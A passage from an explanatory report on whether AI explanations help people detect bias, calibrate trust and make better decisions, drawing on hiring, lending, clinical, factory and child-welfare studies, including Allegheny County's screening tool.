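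The gap can halve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose that people classify 100 female professors and 100 male ones, and misclassify 40 of the women and 20 of the men. After seeing the explanations, they misclassify 35 women and 25 men. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 10, but there are still 60 mistakes. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much it matters to share mistakes equally, but it is certainly a weaker achievement than recognising which professors the AI had got wrong.

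The experiment also shows how easily a company could mislead people about fairness. Participants considered a model fairer because it used words that seemed acceptable, even though it made the same mistakes about the same people. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that removing sensitive features from a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair results, and that including them has sometimes left women or Black people better off. A user who overrides the AI whenever an explanation mentions gender may therefore undo an adjustment that made its decisions fairer.

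### Biased advice in hiring

Many employers treat human review as a safeguard against bias in AI hiring tools. In a survey reported in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), 80% of organisations using these tools said they don't reject applicants without human review.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this safeguard on 528 people, who chose candidates to interview for 16 occupations. In each round, participants picked three of five men. Four were matched for quality, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was unqualified. Participants chose white and other candidates equally often when they worked alone or with an unbiased AI. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time.

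Participants followed the AI whether its bias matched common stereotypes or contradicted them, so they were probably deferring to the AI more than acting on prejudices they already held. Wilson said in the university's article that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious".

The experiment did not include explanations, but it helps show why they might fail. Since the candidates were about equally good, a reviewer who followed the AI made no mistake she could have caught by reading the résumés. An explanation could truthfully cite a white candidate's sales experience, and she would have no reason to object. The bias lay in how often the AI chose white candidates over equally good ones, which explanations of single choices don't show.

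Showing people the outcomes of similar cases might help them notice unfair decisions. Goyal and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment by Dodge and colleagues, explanations of this kind helped people see unfair differences between similar cases. In Goyal and colleagues' own study, one participant overrode the AI's rejection of a woman after noticing that it had accepted a man with the same occupation.

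A language model might also be fairer if it has to give reasons. Tan and colleagues tested this with 18 models. They wrote 100 résumés and made 40 versions of each, keeping the qualifications the same but adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups. Each model compared these versions with the original and also scored them separately, sometimes after writing a two- or three-sentence explanation.

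The models tended to favour résumés with Chinese and white markers over those with Malay and Indian ones. When the models compared résumés, the gap in success rates between the most and least favoured groups averaged 6.5 percentage points without explanations and 7.2 with them. When they scored résumés separately, the gap in how often each group reached the top score rose from 6.3 points to 7.2 with explanations. Some models became fairer and others less fair, with no statistically significant overall change in either direction. This is fairly good evidence that employers can't rely on written explanations to reduce bias, but only weak evidence that explanations make it worse.

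The markers were deliberately stereotypical, and an employer might reasonably value some of them, such as a robotics club. But in a further test, the versions differed only in the stated language, and all four models tested selected the one associated with Chinese candidates most often. None of the jobs required a particular language.

### Disclosure and training

Defenders of explanations can reply that most of these experiments gave people a chart and left them to work out what was wrong. Goyal and colleagues also tested giving people more information. After the first ten applicants, they told participants that the model had failed the 80% rule. They also showed some participants whose model used the applicant's university a chart of how strongly each university was associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applicants. The table shows how the acceptance rate for women changed,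 in percentage points.

| What participants learned | Model used | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model was biased | Gender | +6 | +8 |
| The model was biased | University | +3 | +7 |
| The model was biased, and which colleges were associated with women | University | +8 | +10 |

The estimated increases with and without explanations were not very different, but all three with explanations were statistically significant and none of the three without them were. The groups without explanations were also smaller, with about 50 people each compared with almost 70, so these results don't show that disclosure works only alongside explanations.

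Disclosure also helped people notice the proxy. Participants who learned about both the bias and the colleges rated the model as less fair, with or without explanations. But some still deferred to the model, including one who wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

The most useful comparison for the bank is between people who got both explanations and disclosure and people who got neither. Goyal and colleagues found no significant difference in parity or accuracy between them. This seems to be because disclosure mainly reversed the drop in women's acceptance that explanations had caused. With the university model, explanations lowered women's acceptance by 7 points and full disclosure then raised it by 10. With the gender model, explanations lowered it by 13 points and full disclosure then raised it by 8.

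Daish and colleagues designed an explanation that shows, beside each recommendation, how strongly the model's recommendations favour one ethnic group. They asked 48 people without legal training to grant or deny parole using profiles adapted from the COMPAS data. Each person made some decisions alone, some with an AI's recommendations, and some with both the recommendations and the display. People showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias when they had the display than when they decided alone.

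Most of that benefit may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced across groups, because adding the display to the same recommendations improved fairness only marginally. The researchers also simulated the display's bias scores with a random number generator, so the experiment shows how people respond to a warning of bias, but not whether an accurate warning would help them correct a biased model.

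Training and general warnings are other options. Wilson and colleagues gave some participants an implicit association test before they saw any résumés. The test uses reaction times to measure how closely people associate racial groups with high or low status, and employers use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Those who took it first were 13% more likely to select candidates who went against the stereotype for the job. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which describes three experiments with a fictitious medical task, reports that such warnings make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. Neither intervention explains any decision, so these results aren't evidence that explanations reduce bias.

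The case for explanations is stronger when they are used by auditors, who know what they are looking for. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) cites an Amazon model for ranking résumés, which was reported in 2018 to have learned to mark down those containing the word "women's". A list of influential words could have exposed this at once. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) includes a small study of hate-speech classifiers in which some attribution methods helped people rank models by bias, though others did poorly. Researchers have also designed visualisations that lower people's trust in biased models.

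### Measuring results by group

An auditor can look for bias without explaining any decision, by counting the model's mistakes in each group. Suppose the bank's records include 1,000 men and 1,000 women who repaid their loans, and the model would have wrongly refused 10% of the men and 25% of the women. The auditor can see this gap without knowing whether the cause is gender, postcode or a combination of twenty hobbies, and without relying on an explanation that could mislead her about the model's reasons. The city of Amsterdam found bias in an explainable welfare model this way.

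Researchers have used similar comparisons to find bias in several hiring tools. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) simulated résumé screening by language models and found significant discrimination by gender and race in some systems, especially against Black men. They note that few laws require such audits. One exception is New York City's Local Law 144. According to *BiasLab* (2026), it prohibits employers from using automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias and the results are public.

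To count a model's mistakes in each group, an auditor must know each applicant's group, which lenders often don't record. Prosper's data did not include gender, because American law forbids lenders to consider it. The auditor also needs to know who would have repaid, but nobody finds this out for applicants the bank refused. Finally, she needs enough cases. If a model accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, the margin of error on the 20-point gap is about 4 points with 1,000 applicants of each sex, but about 19 points with 50 of each.

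The résumé test by Tan and colleagues avoids the first two problems. The researchers wrote the résumés themselves, so they knew which group each one suggested. They gave every version the same qualifications, so any consistent difference in outcome came from the group markers. The bank could do the same by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in postcode. But the results would show how the model treats invented applicants, which may differ from how it treats real ones.

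Group results also don't show what causes a gap, which Sonna and Grastien emphasise as a weakness of existing audits. Explanations can help developers look for the cause. If a model refuses women too often and attributions give a lot of weight to postcode, the developers can test whether postcode is responsible, retrain the model and count the mistakes again.

The loan officer can do much less with the same information, because a group's error rate doesn't show her which women the model has wrongly refused. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that it would be better to correct a known bias in the model than to leave it to users, but add that a company can't always do so, for example when it can use the model only through another company's servers.

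## Whether explanations raise trust and restore it after failure

On average, explanations raise people's trust in AI systems, but only a little. They can also raise trust in systems that people shouldn't trust, so an increase doesn't show that users are better off.

### The average effect

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies of explainability and trust published between 2017 and 2024. They found a correlation of about 0.19, so explainability accounted for just under 4% of the variation in trust. They call this correlation moderate in their abstract, but it is weak on the scale they use in the paper, where anything from 0.1 to 0.3 is weak.

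If half the people in a study saw explanations and half did not, a correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a standardised mean difference of about 0.4. Someone picked at random from the group with explanations would then report more trust than someone picked at random from the other group about 61% of the time.

The effect varies a lot between studies. By the paper's estimate, about 78% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. Its figures imply that the true correlation in a new study could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

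Sixty of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, so the average mostly reflects the trust people report, which may differ from how they act. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) cites a study of 223 dermatologists in which trust accounted for at most 24% of the variation in reliance, a correlation of at most about 0.49. If explanations affected reliance only by raising trust, we could multiply this by the average correlation between explainability and trust, which would give a correlation between explainability and reliance of less than 0.1.

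*How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* (Rosenbacke, 2024) describes a survey of 295 Taiwanese physicians, who were more inclined to trust an AI if they found its results more explainable. This correlation can't show that explanations caused the trust, because physicians who already trusted the AI may have rated everything about it more generously, including how clear it was.

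Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets an explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people rated charts about an AI's output with and without an explanation written by a language model. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) compared opaque and explained systems in a manufacturing study, a medical study and a study of non-experts. In *AI Trust* (2023), De Brito Duarte, Correia and colleagues had people play a game in which an AI advised them which mushrooms were safe to eat. The standardised mean differences in the table are approximate.

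| Experiment | Trust without explanation | Trust with explanation | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charts, 5-point scale | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.28 |
| Manufacturing, 7-point scale | 4.95 | 5.27 | 0.34 |
| Medical, 7-point scale | 4.07 | 4.27 | 0.16 |
| Non-experts, 7-point scale | 5.63 | 5.93 | 0.31 |
| Mushrooms, feature attributions, 0 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.98 | 0.43 |
| Mushrooms, counterfactuals, 0 to 7 | 4.50 | 4.60 | 0.09 |

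Four of the six differences are at least three times as large as Haag's estimate of 0.09 for the added effect of explanations on accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different studies with different tasks. Still, explanations seem to increase people's trust in an AI more than they improve the decisions people make with it. That could be harmless if people trusted the AI too little to begin with, but a company that measures only trust will probably overestimate how much its explanations help.

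In the experiment with charts, people's ratings of their own understanding also rose, from 3.61 to 3.96. Such ratings are a poor guide to actual understanding. When Kaufman, Endres and colleagues tested people's understanding of a loan model, test scores had a correlation of only 0.33 with self-rated understanding.

### Doctors and other clinicians

Explanations have mixed effects on the trust of clinicians, who have more reason than most users to care whether an AI is right. In Rosenbacke's review of ten studies, explanations increased trust in five and had no significant effect in three. In the other two, the effect depended on the explanation, and complex or contradictory explanations could reduce trust.

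This count gives the same weight to very different studies. The three studies that found no effect include one with 223 physicians and one with two. One of the five positive studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how it measured trust. Another asked pathologists whether explanations had increased their trust, and 70% agreed, but they may have said what they thought the researchers expected to hear. Rosenbacke rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten studies.

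An explanation can make people more accurate without making them trust the AI more. In the study of 223 physicians, participants examined chest X-rays with AI advice, and some also saw annotations on the images. The annotations made little or no difference to trust, but they made internal and emergency medicine physicians more accurate (p = .042). Radiologists did not benefit significantly.

Later studies include more null results. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024), clinicians used four versions of a breast cancer system with different levels of explanation, and their trust in the first version did not differ significantly from their trust in any of the other three. With every version, they trusted the system more after using it than before. If trust rises after a company introduces explanations, some of the increase may therefore come from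 familiarity with the system.

*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their confidence rose when they saw explanations, but their trust in the model and their reliance on it did not change significantly, and some became less accurate. With ten people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on trust.

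### What people respond to

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) reports that an explanation's format is often more important than its content, which suggests that people don't trust explained systems mainly because they have checked the explanations. Similarly, in a study of 63 surgeons and physicians described in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, explanations in a clinician-friendly format received higher trust scores than raw charts from SHAP, the attribution method that Kaur and colleagues had tested on data scientists. Part of this may be reasonable, because nobody can check an explanation they can't read, but a clear format doesn't make the AI's answer more likely to be right.

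Even the idea of an explanation can raise confidence in an AI. *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care* surveyed health professionals and counted them as highly confident in an AI if they scored it above 60 out of 100. For treatment decisions, 64% of cardiologists were highly confident in an AI, rising to 84% if it gave a rationale for its output. Among allied health professionals, the share rose from 54% to 77%.

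This result is encouraging for a company that wants doctors to adopt its AI, but it is also a warning. Respondents were asked about AI that gives rationales, so their answers can't depend on whether a particular rationale is sound. A language model can write a plausible paragraph to support almost any answer, and this costs a company much less than making the system more accurate. If buyers responded much more strongly to such paragraphs than to accuracy, a company with a worse model could win their trust by presenting better-written explanations.

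In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and surveyed 41. The participants ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as factors in their trust, although they consistently wanted explanations to support their own judgment. These answers show what participants think should influence their trust, but other factors may influence it in practice.

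People's trust in a system can depend more on who built it than on explanations of how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped create a tool that showed their carbon footprints. Detailed breakdowns of the calculations had little effect on the residents' trust. They trusted the tool largely because they believed it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

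The mushroom experiment shows how much accuracy matters when people can see it for themselves. De Brito Duarte and colleagues analysed data from 211 people, who each played the game twice. In one game the AI used a model that was 96% accurate in tests, and in the other it used one that was 60% accurate. Players judged twelve mushrooms per game and learned after each decision whether it was good. They then rated the AI on eight traits, such as "reliable" and "competent".

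The average rating was 5.34 for the accurate AI and 4.05 for the inaccurate one, a difference of 1.29 points. Feature attributions from LIME raised the average by only 0.48 points compared with no explanation. When the researchers asked about trust directly, in a single question, explanations had no significant effect, but accuracy still had a large one.

A loan officer gets less feedback than these players did. She may wait years to learn whether an applicant she approved repays the loan, and she never learns whether one she refused would have. Explanations may therefore influence her trust more than they influenced the players', because she has little other evidence of how accurate the AI is.

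### More trust in a bad system

The LIME explanations increased players' trust ratings about as much for the inaccurate AI as for the accurate one. Judging by the questionnaire alone, the explanations did not help players tell the two apart.

The players' behaviour gives a different picture. This table shows how often they followed the AI's recommendations.

| | No explanation | LIME | Counterfactuals |
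|---|---|---|---|
| AI with 96% accuracy | 84% | 93% | 84% |
| AI with 60% accuracy | 84% | 75% | 81% |

Players without explanations followed both AIs equally often. Those with LIME followed the good AI more and the bad one less, a difference of 18 points. The paper's abstract warns that explanations seem to cause overreliance when an AI's performance is not guaranteed, but these figures suggest the opposite. The warning does fit the questionnaire results, in which people with LIME rated the bad AI higher even though they followed it less.

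One possible reason is that people were rating the explanations as much as the AI. The eight traits included "transparent", and an AI that shows its reasons may deserve a higher score on that trait even if its advice is poor. De Brito Duarte and colleagues also suggest that LIME showed players when a recommendation was uncertain, so they could use their own judgment in those cases. The overall rates can't confirm this, because they don't show whether players rejected the wrong recommendations or the right ones.

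The game had a high-risk version, in which a second poisonous mushroom killed the player's character, and a low-risk version, in which the character fell ill only after eating three. Players in the high-risk version trusted the inaccurate AI less (3.68 against 4.41), but the level of risk made no significant difference to trust in the accurate one.

Atf and Lewis suggest that explanations may lead people to rely too much on incorrect information. They cite a study by Ayoub and colleagues of a model that assessed claims, in which explanations increased trust more for false claims than for true ones. But a model can correctly label a claim as false, so the participants' greater trust was not necessarily a mistake.

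A study of skin disease by Xuhai Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine*, provides clearer evidence. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that explanations from a language model made laypeople more likely to trust the AI's diagnosis whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. If these are percentage points, the AI would have to be right more than about 62% of the time for the gains to exceed the losses. Physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, but they had a different task. Laypeople judged whether moles were cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses for a range of skin conditions, according to HospiMedica.

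Misleading explanations can also fail to reduce trust when they should. Data scientists who saw Kaur and colleagues' rearranged charts were no less willing to deploy a model.

### When better explanations lower trust

In the husky experiment, most of the students who had trusted the bad model stopped trusting it once they saw explanations. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern with 818 people and tested what caused it. Most of the participants knew little or nothing about machine learning.

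The participants saw recommendations from a loan model that used age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. The model was heavily biased against women. In a test set, it recommended loans for 24% of men and 1.4% of women. Each participant saw three scenarios about men, three about women, and a last one comparing a man and a woman whose data differed only in sex but who received different recommendations.

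In the first part of the study, 438 people each saw one of six kinds of explanation. They answered questions that tested whether they understood the model, such as which feature had mattered most, and then rated its fairness and their trust in it. The table shows the average scores for four of the six kinds. A SHAP force plot is a single bar divided into features that raised or lowered the prediction. A ceteris-paribus profile is a set of graphs showing how the prediction would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

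| Explanation | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |

People who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The correlation was −0.28, somewhat stronger than the positive correlation Atf and Lewis found between explainability and trust.

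Kaufman and colleagues then estimated how much of this effect came from people noticing the bias. Each extra point of understanding was associated with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias with 2.35 fewer points of trust. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.63 points of trust for each extra point of understanding. The direct effect of understanding on trust was 0.05, not significantly different from zero, so understanding the model apparently reduced trust only because it revealed the bias.

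Those are correlations, so the team ran three further comparisons, changing either the explanation or the model. The table gives the effects as standardised mean differences.

| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to the ceteris-paribus graphs | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
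| Making the biased model's bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The first comparison confirms that a clearer explanation of a biased model can lower trust in it. In the second, the fairer model had to recommend loans to similar shares of men and women and of older and younger people. It was slightly less accurate than the original (79.0% against 81.4%), but people trusted it more.

In the third and most worrying comparison, the team kept the biased model and redesigned the explanation, adding graphs that showed alternative outcomes. Trust rose by almost half as much as it had when they replaced the model. A company could therefore gain a good part of the trust it would get from fixing its model just by changing a chart, and its applicants would be no better off. Atf and Lewis, crediting Dwyer, distinguish "trust enforcement", which means presenting selected information to make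 people trust a system, from "trust empowerment", which means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide.

The bias in this study was unusually easy to notice. Sex was one of five features, and one scenario showed two applicants who differed only in sex. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that seeing sex listed as a feature may have led people to expect discrimination. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because it included sex and age. A bias that worked through postcode would probably have reduced trust less, since people often fail to recognise proxies.

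The study also doesn't show that good explanations help people tell fair models from unfair ones. To test this, the researchers would have had to show both models with a poor explanation too and check whether the difference in trust was smaller, but they showed the fairer model only with an explanation designed to be easy to understand.

Still, we should want the effect to go in this direction. If an explanation reveals that a model rejects women because they are women, a person who trusts the model less has understood it correctly. Atf and Lewis quote Rudin and colleagues making a similar point, that interpretable models can produce distrust as well as trust and simply let users work out which is appropriate. A better measure of an explanation than average trust would be how much more people trust good systems than bad ones. By that measure, an explanation that raises trust by half a point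 in every system achieves nothing, but one that raises it by half a point in good systems and lowers it by the same amount in bad ones is very useful, even if its average effect is zero.

The average correlation of 0.19 measures how persuasive explanations are, but it can't show whether people were right to be persuaded. A study in which explanations raise trust in a defective model counts in their favour in the pooled average, and one in which they lower it counts against them, even though people should trust that model less.

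### Restoring trust after a failure

In most of these studies, people had only just encountered the system. After a failure, people have a specific reason to doubt a system, and their doubt may be justified. An explanation might persuade them that the failure was a rare accident or that it will happen again.

To measure whether an explanation restores trust, researchers need ratings from before and after the failure, and a comparison group that receives no explanation. Suppose that loan officers rate their trust in the bank's model at 5 out of 7, and that the rating falls to 3 when the model wrongly refuses several good applicants. A month later, officers who were told what went wrong rate their trust at 4. Officers who were told nothing rate it at 3.5, because the model has made no obvious mistakes since. The explanation therefore restored a quarter of the lost trust, although without the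 comparison group it would seem to have restored half. A good study would also have developers repair the model for some officers, to see whether people respond to the repair or only to being told about it.

The mushroom experiment and the loan study by Kaufman and colleagues offer some indirect evidence on this question, though neither was designed to answer it. Players who used the inaccurate mushroom AI could see it fail repeatedly, and they trusted it less than the accurate one. Those who had LIME explanations still gave it higher ratings than those who had none. But the explanations were there from the start, so they may have raised trust before the first mistake and done nothing to repair it afterwards. Half of the players switched from the inaccurate AI to the accurate one. Comparing their ratings of the accurate AI with those of players who used it first would show whether the earlier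 failures had a lasting effect, but the published results average the two orders together.

In both experiments, a better system raised trust more than an explanation did. Trust was 1.29 points higher for the accurate mushroom AI than for the inaccurate one, while adding LIME raised it by 0.48 points. The fairer loan model raised trust by 0.44 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 for the explanation that made the bias less noticeable. This suggests that a company whose system has failed should spend its money on repairing the system first. The evidence about repair is weaker, though, because nobody in the loan study saw the biased model and then its replacement. People who have seen a model discriminate may be slower to believe that the developers have fixed it.

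A refused loan applicant may see the refusal itself as the model's failure. Kaufman and colleagues found that participants trusted the model much more in scenarios where they thought it would give them a loan. Participants who expected a refusal trusted it more if they considered the refusal correct, though this difference was smaller than the one between expecting a loan and expecting a refusal. Participants who either expected a loan or agreed that they shouldn't get one trusted the model more than those who did neither, a large effect (standardised mean difference 1.26).

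An explanation might therefore restore some of a refused applicant's trust by convincing him that the decision was right. That would be good if he had forgotten about two missed payments, but bad if the refusal was a mistake, because he would be less likely to challenge it. However, the researchers didn't randomly assign people to agree or disagree with the model, so people who already trusted it may have been more willing to accept its refusals.

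Also, trust needs restoring only if people lost it when the system failed, and they don't always react strongly enough to failure. Vinas, Blanco and Matute report in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that even physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. If doctors keep accepting a faulty system's advice, an explanation that reassures them will make the problem worse.

The most useful explanation of a failure would probably help people predict the next one. Suppose a bank finds that its lending model is wrong about 30% of self-employed applicants and 5% of everyone else. If it tells a loan officer, she can check self-employed applicants more carefully and continue to rely on the model for the others. Her trust in the model would recover for most applicants but fall for the self-employed. If the bank tells her only that the mistakes came from "unusual income patterns",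 she may feel reassured without knowing which recommendations to doubt.

The effects in these experiments may also be short-lived. The mushroom study took people about 12 minutes in total, and participants in the loan study completed a single survey. Neither study used a deployed product. The researchers built the mushroom AI for the game, and the loan model was trained on census data and never used to decide real applications. A loan officer who works with a model for years will see more failures than any of these participants did, and explanations that reassure her at first may stop doing so after repeated failures.

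## What happens when explained systems are put to use

### Heat maps in a factory

Few studies have examined explanations in ordinary work, and most of those that come close test a whole system rather than its explanations. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* describes the best exception, an experiment at a Siemens electronics factory. The researchers recruited all 48 people available from one shift and gave each 200 product images to approve or reject within 35 minutes. Some products had missing, wrong or faulty components.

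Workers saw each image beside a picture of a faultless product and the AI's quality score, from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). A randomly chosen group also saw a heat map showing where the AI suspected a defect. Both groups saw the same scores, so any difference between the groups beyond chance came from the heat maps.

The team ran a similar experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The table gives the results of both experiments. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items people caught and the share of sound items they passed, so guessing scores 50%.

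| | Factory: score alone | Factory: score and heat map | X-rays: score alone | X-rays: score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The factory workers gained 7.7 points from the heat maps (95% interval roughly 3 to 12). That is about one standard deviation, more than ten times the average added effect in Haag's meta-analysis. Workers with heat maps also caught 93.0% of the defective products, compared with 82.0% for those without them. Both groups took about five seconds per image.

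Most of the gain came from workers catching up with the AI, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on its own. Workers who saw only the score did 7 points worse than the AI, and those with heat maps did slightly better than it. The workers with heat maps also overrode more of the wrong predictions, so they weren't just accepting everything. Few experiments on explanations have found both improvements.

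The likely reason is that these heat maps were easy to check. A worker could compare the marked spot with the same spot on the faultless product and see whether the AI had reacted to a missing component or a speck of dust. The radiologists had no healthy version of the patient's lungs for comparison. With heat maps, they followed more correct predictions but overrode fewer wrong ones. Radiologists with and without heat maps found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the gain came from fewer false alarms.

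The factory experiment has a strong design and realistic participants, but it was a timed simulation of the job, so it can't show whether fewer faulty products would reach customers or whether workers would still look at the heat maps after six months.

### Whether busy clinicians look

A trial in a hospital emergency department suggests that people may stop consulting an AI system even when its outputs are sound. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week study in *Nature Medicine* of an assistant built from several language models. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but the share of doctors using the assistant fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

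The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift. A doctor with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 17% chance six hours later. The odds were about three times as high for radiology consultations. This fits the idea from the maze experiments that people weigh the effort of using help against what they expect to gain.

The study counted how often doctors opened the tool, not how often they read its explanations. It also covered only one department for one month, so some of the decline may be due to the novelty wearing off. Still, doctors can't read the explanations if they don't open the tool. The Siemens heat maps appeared on the screen without a click, which probably helped.

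Explanations may also leave out what clinicians want. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about how a system worked than about how to act on its output within their usual routine, while the experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians largely relied on institutions to establish that a system deserved trust. Sixteen interviews can't show how common these views are, but they suggest one reason why clinics might not adopt explainable AI. Ud Din and colleagues report that clinics still make little use of it, and only 12 of the 51 studies in their review appeared in journals aimed mainly at practising clinicians.

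### Child-welfare staff who had only a score

Staff at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have corrected an AI's errors without being given any explanation of its output. They decide which reports of possible neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have had the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a model that uses county records to give each report a risk score from 1 to 20. The default is to investigate the reports with the highest scores, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to.

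For more than a year, a technical fault fed the model zeros in place of some families' records, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this accident to study how people respond to a faulty AI. They recalculated the scores the model should have given and compared them with those staff saw.

Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and around 30% of the rest. Of the families investigated in this range, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. When such a score wrongly made investigation the default, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that default.

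The tool showed neither the reasons for its scores nor the values of its inputs, but staff knew what the caller had alleged and could open the county's records, which still contained the correct family history. They knew how to read those records because they had made these decisions without a score before 2016.

According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, an explanation that listed the model's inputs might have exposed the fault, because a worker would have seen a zero where she knew there was a history. But it might also have discouraged staff from opening the original records. None of the staff had such a list, so we can't tell from this case which effect would have been larger.

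Staff may not have recognised which scores were wrong. They could have appeared to correct the tool's errors by giving its score limited weight in every case, just as staff who ignored it completely would. They did not ignore it, since they investigated 71% of the highest-risk reports after the tool arrived, up from 58% before. The study is therefore better evidence that independent information protects people from a faulty AI than that people can identify its faults.

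### Racial gaps in Allegheny

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the same staff also corrected for racial disparities in the tool. It compared staff decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored at least 15. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis with better data from the county. These are the corrected shares of children whose reports led to an investigation.

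| | Black children | White children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |

Staff using the tool treated Black and white children much more equally than the tool alone would have, but barely more equally than staff did before they had it. The largest gap in the table is hypothetical, because the county has never let the tool decide alone.

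The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In the original analysis the tool alone was 4.5 points more accurate than staff, and in the new one it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer conclude which is better.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) finds a clearer improvement over a longer period, 2010 to 2020. By its estimates, the tool reduced the racial gap in investigations by 3.3 points, from about 11, and roughly halved the gap in how often the county removed children from their homes within three months. The effect was concentrated among high-scoring reports, which suggests that the default to investigate accounts for much of it. The study mainly compares the years before and after the tool arrived, so other changes that affected Black and white families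 differently could have contributed. Two of the three authors also helped to develop the tool.

In 2021, Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed 13 staff members to learn how they used the score. One caseworker wanted to decline a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and investigating the family would achieve nothing. Another recommended investigating a report with a score of 11 because it combined alleged drug use, young children, earlier truancy and serious dental problems. One or two of these alone would not have been enough.

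Many staff also thought that the tool scored families with long official records too high, so they discounted those scores. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a research group's blog post, quotes a worker saying that someone's imprisonment ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". Black families tend to have more official records, so discounting these scores would narrow the racial gap even when staff were not thinking about race.

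The staff therefore had a rough idea of what the tool used and left out, but not of why it gave any particular score. Several thought that using public services raised a family's score, but they may have been wrong. According to the county, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families.

The strongest evidence that such a tool can reduce errors comes from a randomised trial in another American county. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) let child-welfare teams consult a similar score for some families but not others (total sample 4,681). Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams did not investigate more families overall, and they did not simply pick those with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them some of the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on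 what had changed.

This trial measured harm to children, which matters more than agreement with a model. But it compared having a score with not having one, so it can't show what explanations would have added. Together with the Allegheny cases, it shows that experienced staff with their own evidence can use a score well without an explanation of each case.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Staff in Allegheny were able to limit an AI's bias without explanations, but Amsterdam's experience shows that even a readable model can be biased. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and treat groups more fairly than its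 caseworkers did.

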